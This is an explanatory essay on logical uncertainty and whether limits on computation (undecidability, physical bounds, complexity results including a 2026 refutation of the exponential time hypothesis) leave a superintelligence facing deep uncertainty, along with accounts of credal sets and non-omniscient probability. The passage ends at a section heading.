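# Logical uncertainty and whether limits on computation leave a superintelligence with deep uncertainty

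## What logical uncertainty and deep uncertainty are

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows, such as the output of a program one has not had time to run. Deep uncertainty, a term from policy analysis, means that decision makers do not know or cannot agree on the right model, its probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A superintelligence, a reasoner far more capable than any human, would still run on finite hardware and might never work out many consequences of its own beliefs. The dispute is over whether it could handle this logical uncertainty with ordinary probabilities, or whether it would face deep uncertainty, with no single probability justified and reason to prefer options that do acceptably well across many.

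In 1967, Leonard Savage, a statistician who did much to found the modern theory of rational choice, raised a logical difficulty for that theory in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*. Under the theory, a rational person's credences (degrees of belief from 0 to 1) obey the laws of probability. The person picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Savage imagined someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. This demand follows from axioms that look harmless, though philosophers have since proposed weaker versions of the theory that drop it.

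The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the axioms in their usual form. Start with a set Ω of all the ways the world could be, and treat each proposition as the set of those ways in which it is true. The whole set Ω gets probability 1 and the empty set gets 0. Where two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. A logical truth holds however the world turns out, so as a set it is simply Ω, and its probability is 1. Now suppose that X entails Y. Every state in which X holds is then a state in which Y holds, so Y consists of X plus whatever states remain, and

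p(Y) = p(X) + p(Y and not X).

Probabilities are never negative, so if X implies Y, p(Y) is at least as large as p(X), and anyone who is certain of X must be certain of Y. Knowing with certainty every logical consequence of what one believes is called logical omniscience. The argument holds however many steps it takes to get from X to Y, so it applies equally to a consequence one line away and to one that would take longer than the age of the universe to derive.

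The definition of π and the rules of arithmetic entail every digit of π, so a person who is certain of both must, by the probability axioms, give probability 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. Almost nobody reasons this way about distant digits. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for the 10^100th digit and supposes that the reader gives each candidate a probability of about 1/10. At that probability, a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the digit is 7 is worth about 1 dollar, but under the axioms it is worth either 10 dollars or nothing.

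The problem extends beyond mathematics, because the standard account of learning from evidence also assumes logical omniscience. In that account, a reasoner who observes something raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowers the rest. To do so, the reasoner has to know what each hypothesis implies, as the Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* points out. A physicist who has not yet worked out what a new theory predicts for an experiment cannot use the result to update the theory's probability, even though the equations already determine the prediction.

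### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about the world that no amount of calculation from present knowledge would remove. For example, to find out how many fish are in a lake, someone has to count them. The stock example of logical uncertainty is a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but does not know what the program outputs. A faster computer would help with this kind of uncertainty. The example appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the theory behind reliable artificial reasoners.

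MIRI adds that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. It usually comes mixed with empirical uncertainty. For example, a climate model may be too large to run, but its equations and starting data already determine what temperature it would give for 2080, so not knowing that figure is logical uncertainty. Whether the equations accurately describe the real ocean and clouds is an empirical question, which would remain open even after the model had been run. An analyst estimating the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 has to combine both kinds of uncertainty in one number.

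People already face logical uncertainty with smaller models. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for energy-efficient technology by simulating a population of energy users. They had built the model and could run it whenever they liked, but it allowed far too many combinations of parameters to try them all. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations to represent the rest. They did not know what the model implied for any combination outside that sample, even though they had everything they needed to find out.

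### Deep uncertainty

The term "deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis and builds on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where one can calculate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where one cannot. A roulette wheel presents risk in this sense, while the prospects of an untried invention present uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, gives the most influential definition of deep uncertainty. It applies the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that relate the main forces at work, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an undated overview of the field, uses almost the same wording.

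The part of the definition about disagreement comes from public policy, where, as Lempert and colleagues observe, each contending party will favour the probabilities that support its case. A solitary reasoner has no such opponents, so the part that matters for logical uncertainty is the one about not knowing, especially not knowing the probabilities.

Lempert and colleagues accept that where the assumptions behind expected value hold, formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision. But they argue that over a century or so those assumptions fail. A new technology or a political upheaval may matter more than everything else, no one can know how likely it is, and a policy tuned to the best guess may do badly if the guess is wrong. They recommend that analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for strategies that do reasonably well, compared with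 the alternatives, across a wide range of them. Analysts then use the computer to search for futures in which a favoured strategy fails. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, repeats the warning that tools built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

Lempert and colleagues treat calculation mostly as the reliable step in their method. They argue that people lose track of long causal chains, whereas computers can trace the implications of an assumption without error, however long the chain, so they place the deep uncertainty in the assumptions. They concede that no present or prospective machine could list every plausible future, and instead use software that produces any particular future on demand. That compromise is workable for a policy analyst, but a reasoner whose ignorance consists mainly of calculations it has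 not done is uncertain about the step they treat as reliable.

Deep uncertainty also comes in degrees. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a scale developed by Walker and colleagues. It starts with cases that statistics can describe adequately, moves to cases where we can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and ends with cases where we don't even know that we don't know. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level just after the statistical one, for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no exact figure.

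### Credal sets and rules of choice

A credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief no single distribution captures. "Convex" means that any blend of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For a yes-or-no question, a credal set is an interval that includes its endpoints, such as every probability from 0.4 to 0.8. One can picture the set as a committee whose members each hold exact credences but disagree with one another.

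Credal sets can represent differences in evidence that single probabilities leave out. Suppose a person has watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and has never seen a second coin, whose bias could be anything. A single probability for heads would be 0.5 in both cases. With credal sets, the first coin gets the single value 0.5 and the second gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

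That difference affects how people bet. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they maximise expected value, the first preference implies that they consider red more probable than blue. The second implies that they consider "not red" more probable than "not blue", and therefore blue more probable than red. No single probability distribution satisfies both. Whether these choices are rational is disputed, but credal sets at least allow for them.

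For a reasoner with a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, so the reasoner needs a rule for comparing ranges. A robust rule is any rule that favours options that do acceptably across a range of models or distributions. Under the maxmin rule, the reasoner chooses the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest. Under minimax regret, the reasoner calculates how far each option falls below the best available option under each distribution, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Maximality is more permissive than either, since it rules out an option only if some other option has higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

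An example shows the difference between logical uncertainty and deep uncertainty. Option A pays 100 if a certain long program outputs 1 and loses 100 if it outputs anything else. Option B pays 10 whatever the program does. The reasoner knows the program but has no time to run it and must choose now (whether to do more computing first is a separate decision). If p is the probability that the program outputs 1, the expected value of A is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which is higher than B's when p is above 0.55.

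| Probability of output 1 | Expected value of A | Value of B | Shortfall if one picks A | Shortfall if one picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

A reasoner with a credence of exactly 0.6 assigns A an expected value of 20 and chooses it. If the reasoner instead has a credal set from 0.4 to 0.8, A's worst expected value is −20 and B's is 10, so maxmin picks B. Minimax regret picks A, because A falls short of B by at most 30, while B can fall short of A by as much as 50. Maximality permits both, since B has the higher expected value at 0.4 and A has the higher expected value at 0.8.

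Minimax regret and plain expected value both select A here. A's largest shortfall depends only on the lower end of the interval, and B's only on the upper end. A's is smaller exactly when the interval's midpoint is above 0.55, and here the midpoint is 0.6. With two options and one yes-or-no question, minimising the largest regret over an interval therefore gives the same choice as maximising expected value at its midpoint. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the midpoint drops to 0.5, the largest shortfalls become 110 for A and 90 for B, and minimax regret selects B.

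With more options, maxmin can depart further from expected value. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. Maxmin selects a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Yet for every chance of heads in the interval, some other bet has a higher expected value, so nobody who maximised expected value with a single distribution would choose the sure payment. Maximality keeps it along with three others, because no single alternative has a higher expected value across the whole interval. Troffaes also notes that maximality permits fewer options as a credal set shrinks, whereas maxmin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance.

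These tools were developed for uncertainty about things like coins, urns and climates. A program is different because it has only one possible output, which a reasoner with enough time could derive. Philosophers who argue about credal sets have mostly tested their views on a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which would have no logical uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of exact credences think people lack them only because they lack computing power and insight into their own minds. Opponents reply that even a reasoner without those limits may lack exact credences, and perhaps should, when the evidence is poor.

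A far-off digit of π can be compared to the throw of a die, but an arbitrary program may be more like a case invented by the philosopher Adam Elga. In that case, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and an onlooker has to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are therefore two questions to answer. The first is whether every physical reasoner, however powerful, must be uncertain about what its own beliefs imply. If so, the second is whether that uncertainty is like the throw of a die with known odds or like deep uncertainty.

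## Why no physical reasoner can know everything its beliefs imply

No program can work out everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, however fast it runs. A superintelligence that accepts those axioms and runs as a program is therefore not logically omniscient. Physics and the theory of computation add further limits, which matter more in practice because they apply even to questions that a program could answer given enough time. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits and only conjectured others, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the best-known conjectures.

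### What no program can compute

The halting problem is the task of telling, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no program can do this in every case. If a program H always gave the right answer, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D first runs H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H's answer is wrong.

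The same difficulty arises when a reasoner tries to work out what its beliefs imply. Suppose it believes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If a program stops, the axioms entail that it stops, because the record of its run can be turned into a proof. If the program never stops, the sentence "this program stops" is false and does not follow from the axioms. A method for telling which sentences follow from the axioms would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A machine that goes through all possible proofs in turn will eventually find a proof of any sentence that has one. But until it finds a proof, it has no general way to tell whether the sentence has a very long proof or none.

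Turing's result rules out a single method that determines, for every program, whether it halts. People can see at a glance that many programs halt, and a reasoner might settle any number of harder cases one by one. Every digit of π is computable, so the halting problem does not explain why Savage's gambler does not know a remote digit.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study how far probabilities can cover what proof cannot reach. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had set two conditions for a system of credences fit for science. Its language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, so it should include at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable by a machine. Mercier and colleagues examine a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. They prove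 that no such probabilities can be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed.

Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability. A set of numbers is definable in arithmetic if some formula is true of exactly the numbers in the set. The formula may use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". If every program is given a code number, the code numbers of the programs that eventually stop form a definable set, because a program belongs to this group exactly when there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. But no program can correctly determine, for every number, whether it is in that set.

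The proof uses a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. If every sentence of arithmetic has a code number, formulas about numbers can describe sentences. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences. If such a formula existed, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula is false of that sentence's own code. The sentence would then be true if and only if it was not true.

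Now suppose that some formula did define the probabilities. Probabilities are real numbers, so defining them means defining a function g that gives, for every sentence and every n, a fraction within 2^−n of the sentence's probability. A contradiction follows in three steps.

1. Collect the arithmetical sentences for which g is within 2^−n of 1 for every n. These are exactly the ones with probability 1. Because g is definable, so is the collection.
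2. Every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 by assumption. Every falsehood has a true negation, so its own probability is 0.
3. The collection therefore contains all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else, which makes arithmetical truth definable and contradicts Tarski's theorem.

Gaifman and Snir had already stated the result in roughly this form, without a proof. They avoided the problem by requiring probabilities to be definable only for simple empirical sentences, since these determine all the other probabilities. Mercier and colleagues object that a reasoner would then have no definable credences about arithmetic, even though arithmetic was included to allow credences about richer statements.

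Giving probability 1 to every arithmetical truth requires more than logical omniscience, because some truths do not follow from the axioms, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Mercier and colleagues therefore also consider probabilities that depend on what the axioms prove. These probabilities can be definable, but they are still not computable.

No program can compute probabilities that obey the usual laws and give 1 to every theorem of arithmetic. If one could, a program could also go through all sentences in order, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list so that the whole list always has a probability above zero. At least one of the two always works, and the program could find it by computing the probabilities precisely enough. The finished list would be consistent with the axioms and settle every question in arithmetic, but Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser proved in the 1930s that no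 program can produce such a list.

A machine therefore cannot have credences that obey all the laws of probability over the whole of arithmetic, even if it is unsure of most sentences. It can compute probabilities that obey them for a small enough part of arithmetic, such as the sentences that quantify only over numbers below a stated bound, though Mercier and colleagues reject that restriction as draconian. A machine could also hold credences that violate the laws at any given moment and correct those violations as it computes.

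### Predicting a system that can run the predictor

A related argument applies to prediction. Suppose a program P takes the text of any other program and forecasts whether it will output 0 or 1. We can then write a program C that runs P on C's own text and outputs the number P did not forecast. If P gives a forecast, that forecast is wrong. If P never finishes, C never outputs anything, and P does not report this. More data about the world would not help, because P already has the full text of C and of itself, which together determine what C does.

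Forecasting with probabilities does not avoid the problem. If C outputs 1 whenever P gives that outcome a probability below 1/2, and outputs 0 otherwise, then P never gives more than 1/2 to C's output. If P always gives exactly 1/2 because that seems the safest forecast, C outputs 0 every time, and anyone who watched a long run of such programs would see that 1/2 was a poor estimate.

A reasoner that makes forecasts about itself can end up in P's position, because it always has access to its own forecasts. If it always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, every such forecast will be wrong. Even a reasoner that doesn't behave this way cannot learn its own decision early by simulating itself exactly, because the simulated reasoner would have to run a simulation of its own, and so on without end.

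The argument works only if C can run P to the end or see P's forecast before acting. A weather system can do neither, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A predictor with far more computing power than everything around it could avoid the problem in most cases by keeping its forecasts private. The argument therefore matters most for a reasoner whose environment contains others about as powerful as itself.

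Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, tries to extend such results to a reasoner's knowledge of its own foresight. In a chaotic system, a small error ε in the starting measurements grows roughly in proportion to e^(λt), where λ measures how chaotic the system is. The error exceeds a tolerance δ after a time of about (1/λ) log(δ/ε), so doubling the measurement's accuracy extends the forecast by only a fixed amount. This limit comes from ordinary empirical uncertainty. Ganguly also claims that no reasoner can compute, for every such system, how far ahead its predictions hold. This claim is plausible but unproved, because the supporting argument is only a sketch that likens the question to the halting problem without showing how an answer to one would yield an answer to the other.

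### Physical limits on speed and memory

A program that would eventually finish is of little use if no physical machine could run it. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses quantum mechanics to derive a limit on computing speed. A computer performs an operation by moving a physical system into a state distinguishable from the old one. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to make this change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.

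To find the limit for one kilogram of matter, Lloyd puts all of its energy to work. By E = mc², that is about 8.99 × 10^16 joules, so the maximum is

2 × 8.99 × 10^16 / (π × 1.05 × 10^−34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

The computer's design doesn't change the total. Dividing the energy among N parallel processors, for example, makes each one run N times more slowly. Real laptops fall far short of the limit, partly because almost all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't used for computing. Lloyd cautions that engineers may never reach the limit.

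Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same reasoning to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. If ρ is the density of matter, t the age of the universe and c the speed of light, the energy in that region is roughly ρc² times a volume of c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far, ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. With a density of about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years, this comes to roughly 10^120 operations.

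The number of distinguishable states the matter can take also limits its memory. Lloyd estimates this limit at about 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity can also store information. Nobody can calculate the second figure properly without a quantum theory of gravity. All these figures are accurate only to within about an order of magnitude.

The limits determine how large a space a computer could search by trying every possibility. A string of n bits can take 2^n values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The table assumes that checking each value takes one operation.

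| Computer | Operations | Largest exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| All computers built up to about 2001 (Lloyd's deliberately high estimate) | 2 × 10^31 | about 104 bits |
| One kilogram at the physical limit, for a second | 5.4 × 10^50 | about 168 bits |
| One kilogram at the physical limit, for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | about 193 bits |
| The universe so far | 10^120 | about 398 bits |

Testing a candidate normally takes many operations. If each test takes a million, every figure in the last column drops by 20. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to search in about the square root of the usual number of steps, which would roughly double the number of bits. Either way, a puzzle with a thousand yes-or-no unknowns is too large to solve by brute force.

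The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Ten years at that rate would let an exhaustive search cover about 33 more bits. The report also says that AI far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent.

Finding a digit of π does not require a search, but it can still take too long to be practical. Every known method for finding the nth digit takes at least about n steps. At that rate, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need more than 10^41 years to find the 10^100th digit. Lloyd's bounds do not rule out a faster method, because they limit how many steps a computer can take, not how many a problem needs.

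### Problems that need too many steps

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the question. The time hierarchy theorem, one of the field's basic results, dates from 1965 work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns and relies on no unproved assumption. It shows that some problems can be solved in about 2^n steps on questions of length n, but not in n², n^10 or any other fixed power of n.

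The proof is the halting argument with a time limit. A program D takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for up to 2^n steps, and then gives the opposite answer. If some much faster program gave the same answers as D, D would have time to finish running it on its own text and would then give the opposite answer. So no much faster program gives the same answers as D.

The problem in that proof is artificial, but the consequences of some very simple beliefs are just as hard to work out. A reasoner might believe only the basic facts about adding whole numbers and have no notion of multiplying them. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that a program can decide every question in this arithmetic, so nothing like the halting problem arises. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such program needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some sentences of length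 n, where c is a fixed positive number. That is more than 10^120 steps once cn reaches 9. The theorem doesn't establish how long those sentences are, since c may be small. But they exist, so a physical reasoner will fail to decide some consequences of its beliefs about addition alone.

### Inference in Bayesian networks

Most reasoning is about more ordinary questions, where the known limits are conditional. Statisticians and computer scientists often represent a complicated set of beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has arrows from the variables it directly depends on and a small table of probabilities. Fifty yes-or-no variables have about 10^15 joint combinations. But if each variable depends directly on at most three others, 400 numbers are enough to fix the probability of every combination. Inference means calculating the probability of one variable once others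 have been observed. Until the reasoner finishes that calculation, its uncertainty about the answer is logical.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is hard by encoding satisfiability problems in them. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of yes-or-no variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of values. Cooper represented each variable by a fair coin toss and added nodes that evaluate the formula step by step. The probability that the last node comes out true is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve satisfiability quickly.

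Approximating conditional probabilities is also hard, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. Suppose a program could always estimate a conditional probability to within some fixed error smaller than 1/2. Given a formula that has a solution, the program could estimate the probability that the first variable is "yes" if the whole formula is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has "yes" for that variable. If the estimate is below 1/2, the real probability is below one, so some solution has "no" there. The program could fix that value and repeat the process for each remaining variable until it had a solution. If the formula had no solution, a quick check of the final values would show that they don't satisfy it. Even very rough estimates would therefore be enough to solve satisfiability.

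Whether satisfiability is hard depends on whether P equals NP, which is an open question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Satisfiability is in NP, and every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability exists only if P equals NP. Cooper's result and Dagum and Luby's therefore rule out fast general algorithms only if P and NP differ.

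### P versus NP and the exponential time hypothesis in December 2026

AI systems have settled several famous mathematical questions in 2026, but P versus NP remains open. In their November paper, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still had to assume that P and NP differ. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for an answer, discussed recent work on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December (2026), but mentioned no result on P versus NP.

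A stronger conjecture has fallen. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed ε above zero such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps. In late October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released AI-generated proofs that this is false. Their algorithms need only

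2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O stands for multiplication by some constant. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The new exponent tends to zero as a fraction of n, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables. This factor must also be multiplied by a large constant.

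Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that an improved version of Anthropic's method becomes faster than the best existing algorithms for general 3-SAT only at around 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. Even for sparse formulas, with as many clauses as variables, the crossover is at about 2^420 clauses, which exceeds Lloyd's limit of 10^120 bits for the universe. Using a simplified count of the running time, Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could be faster than the existing ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. These algorithms therefore don't help a reasoner that has to fit in the universe, although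 a different kind of algorithm might.

It also leaves many other problems as they were. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithms don't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT produces far too many variables. Arguments that relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard no longer hold, but those problems may still be hard.

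Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older, weaker conjecture from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis. Under it, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in only about 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1, such as 0.9. The new algorithms do not violate it, and most of the old hardness results survive under it with slightly smaller exponents. Still, researchers had built hundreds of results on the exponential time hypothesis before it failed, so it would be rash to treat its replacement as settled.

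Bayesian inference is less exposed to such surprises, because the results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby need only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ. But we can also infer less from that assumption about actual machines. If P and NP differ, the number of steps the best algorithm for satisfiability takes might still be only slightly more than a fixed power of n, the number of variables, and the algorithm might be practical for formulas of moderate size. If P and NP are equal, the best algorithm might take n^100 steps, which for a thousand variables is 10^300, far too many for any computer to carry out.

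### Hard cases and typical cases

These hardness results describe the worst case, which a reasoner may seldom meet. Satisfiability solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables that engineers produce when they check chips and software. Inference in a Bayesian network is fast when the network branches like a tree. These examples could suggest that a clever reasoner would find most of the questions it cares about easy.

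A reasoner that misses even one consequence of its beliefs is not logically omniscient, so the objection does not show that logical omniscience is possible. The objection is still relevant to how much uncertainty a powerful reasoner would have about practical matters.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies a simple decision with a few possible states of the world and a few actions. The decision maker knows exactly how each state produces signals. A regulator, for instance, might know how a trial and a laboratory turn a drug's true safety into a test report, and only has to read the report and choose. Liu proves that the choice is trivial if one action is best in every state, but that otherwise no fast algorithm makes the best choice for every signal-producing process. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm can tell whether more than half of the true/false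 assignments to a logical formula's variables make it true, which is safer than assuming P ≠ NP.

Settling for a good choice instead of the best one may still require too much computation. Suppose that approving a safe drug is worth 10, approving an unsafe one is worth 1, and rejecting either is worth 5. A regulator who always rejects gets at least half of the best attainable value, whether or not the drug is safe. By Liu's theorem, if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than half after every signal. The proof uses a signal that appears only when random inputs solve a puzzle, so interpreting the signal requires knowing which puzzles have solutions.

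Signals like that can be extremely rare, and a reasonable decision maker might accept doing badly on them. Liu therefore also considers a weaker requirement, a good average over all signals. In the drug example, if safe and unsafe are equally likely, always approving earns 5.5 on average, about 73 per cent of the 7.5 that someone who knew the truth would earn. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage of the best achievable average for every process. This result needs a further assumption, roughly that no fast randomised method can always tell whether two random processes produce nearly the same outputs or almost entirely different ones.

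If the process can produce only a modest number of different signals, however, choosing well on average is no longer difficult. The decision maker can simulate the process many times, count how often each state led to each signal, and choose based on the counts. Rare signals will be missing from the counts, but they hardly affect the average.

Liu's result only partly answers the worst-case objection. Although it averages over the signals from a given process, it still requires an algorithm that works for every process, including those a mathematician designed to be difficult. Such processes may be rare in nature, but other agents have reasons to create them, and cryptographers look for problems that they expect to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst. A reasoner that intercepts a rival's encrypted plans may be unable to read them even when it has all the information it needs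 to do so.

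## Keeping probability without logical omniscience

The probability axioms require logical omniscience, which no physical reasoner can have. Since the 1960s, philosophers have looked for weaker rules that allow uncertainty about logic but keep as much of probability theory as possible. They first had to address the Dutch book argument, the best-known reason for obeying the axioms.

The argument treats a person's credence in a claim as the price, in dollars, at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket on each, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose credences break the axioms would accept some set of bets that loses money in every possible case.

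The argument seems to count against Savage's gambler too. If the remote digit of π is 7, a gambler with a credence of 1/10 would sell a ticket that pays $1 on 7 for 10 cents and lose 90 cents. The loss is certain because the digit could not be anything else.

### Betting over what one has not ruled out

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the argument depends on which cases count as possible. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take the gambler's money, but so can a bookmaker who already knows who won a race. Neither loss shows that the gambler reasoned badly. On Hacking's view, a person's bets reveal irrationality only if they lose in every case the person has not yet ruled out. He called these cases personally possible, and some of them may be logically impossible.

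Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, turns this idea into an exact rule. Each claim to which a person gives a credence can be true (1) or false (0), and the person may have ruled out some combinations of these values. The credences must be a weighted average of the remaining combinations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the person has ruled out exactly the logically impossible combinations, the rule is equivalent to the usual probability axioms.

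An example adapted from Pettigrew shows what the rule requires before and after a proof. A reasoner has credences about whether each of three programs, P, Q and R, outputs 1. R runs the other two and outputs 1 if at least one of them does, but the reasoner has not yet read R's code, so it treats all eight combinations as possible. If its credence is 1/4 for P and 2/3 for Q, its credence for R can be anything, even 1/10.

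After reading the code, the reasoner can rule out four combinations. The probability of R must now be at least that of Q and at most the sum of the probabilities of P and Q, so it must lie between 2/3 and 11/12. Suppose the reasoner assigns R a credence of 3/4. The three credences then determine the weights of the remaining combinations, which the table gives in twelfths.

| Combination | Weight before the proof | Weight after the proof |
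|---|---|---|
| P and Q both output 1 | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only P outputs 1 | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only Q outputs 1 | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither outputs 1 | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The reasoner then proves that P and Q never both output 1. It removes the first row and scales up the others so that they add to 1 again. Its credence for P falls from 1/4 to 1/10, for Q from 2/3 to 6/10, and for R from 3/4 to 7/10. R's credence now equals the sum of the other two, as the axioms require for claims that exclude each other. Pettigrew shows that someone who plans to update in any other way can suffer a sure loss across bets made before and after the proof.

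The updating rule gives exact numbers here because only one set of weights fits the credences. It constrains the earlier step much less. If the reasoner had given R a credence of 1/10 before reading the code, many sets of weights over the eight combinations would have fitted its three credences. Depending on which set it used, its new credence for R could have been anything from 0 to 1. When a reasoner learns something it had never given a credence to, such as how R works, its old credences do little to determine its new ones.

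Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, doubts that rules of this kind require anything. He is arguing against the philosopher Robbie Williams, whose view is closely related to Hacking's. A student might follow a proof and be certain of its premises but remain unsure of its conclusion. The student can always reply that, as far as they are concerned, the conclusion might be false. The impossible case is then still open, and the student has broken no rule.

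Pettigrew answers that the rule can still apply to particular people. He has taught logic for years and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". He has therefore ruled out every case in which this fails, so he would be irrational to doubt it, even though a beginner might not be. This answer works only if there is a fact about what someone has ruled out, separate from how confident they are. That fact may be hard to establish for a person, but a machine could record its finished proofs, and anyone could check its credences against the record.

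A machine's record would create a different difficulty, because separate discoveries can together rule out more than the reasoner notices. Someone who knows the rules of sudoku and has read the clues has enough information to reject every grid except the solution, but may take an hour to find it. If the rules and clues have already ruled out the other grids, Pettigrew's rule requires them to be certain of the solution straight away. Pettigrew holds that people can't rule out every case in which a claim is false without realising it. That is plausible if they consider cases one at a time, but a large enough puzzle has too many cases for any physical reasoner to check that way.

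### Smaller languages

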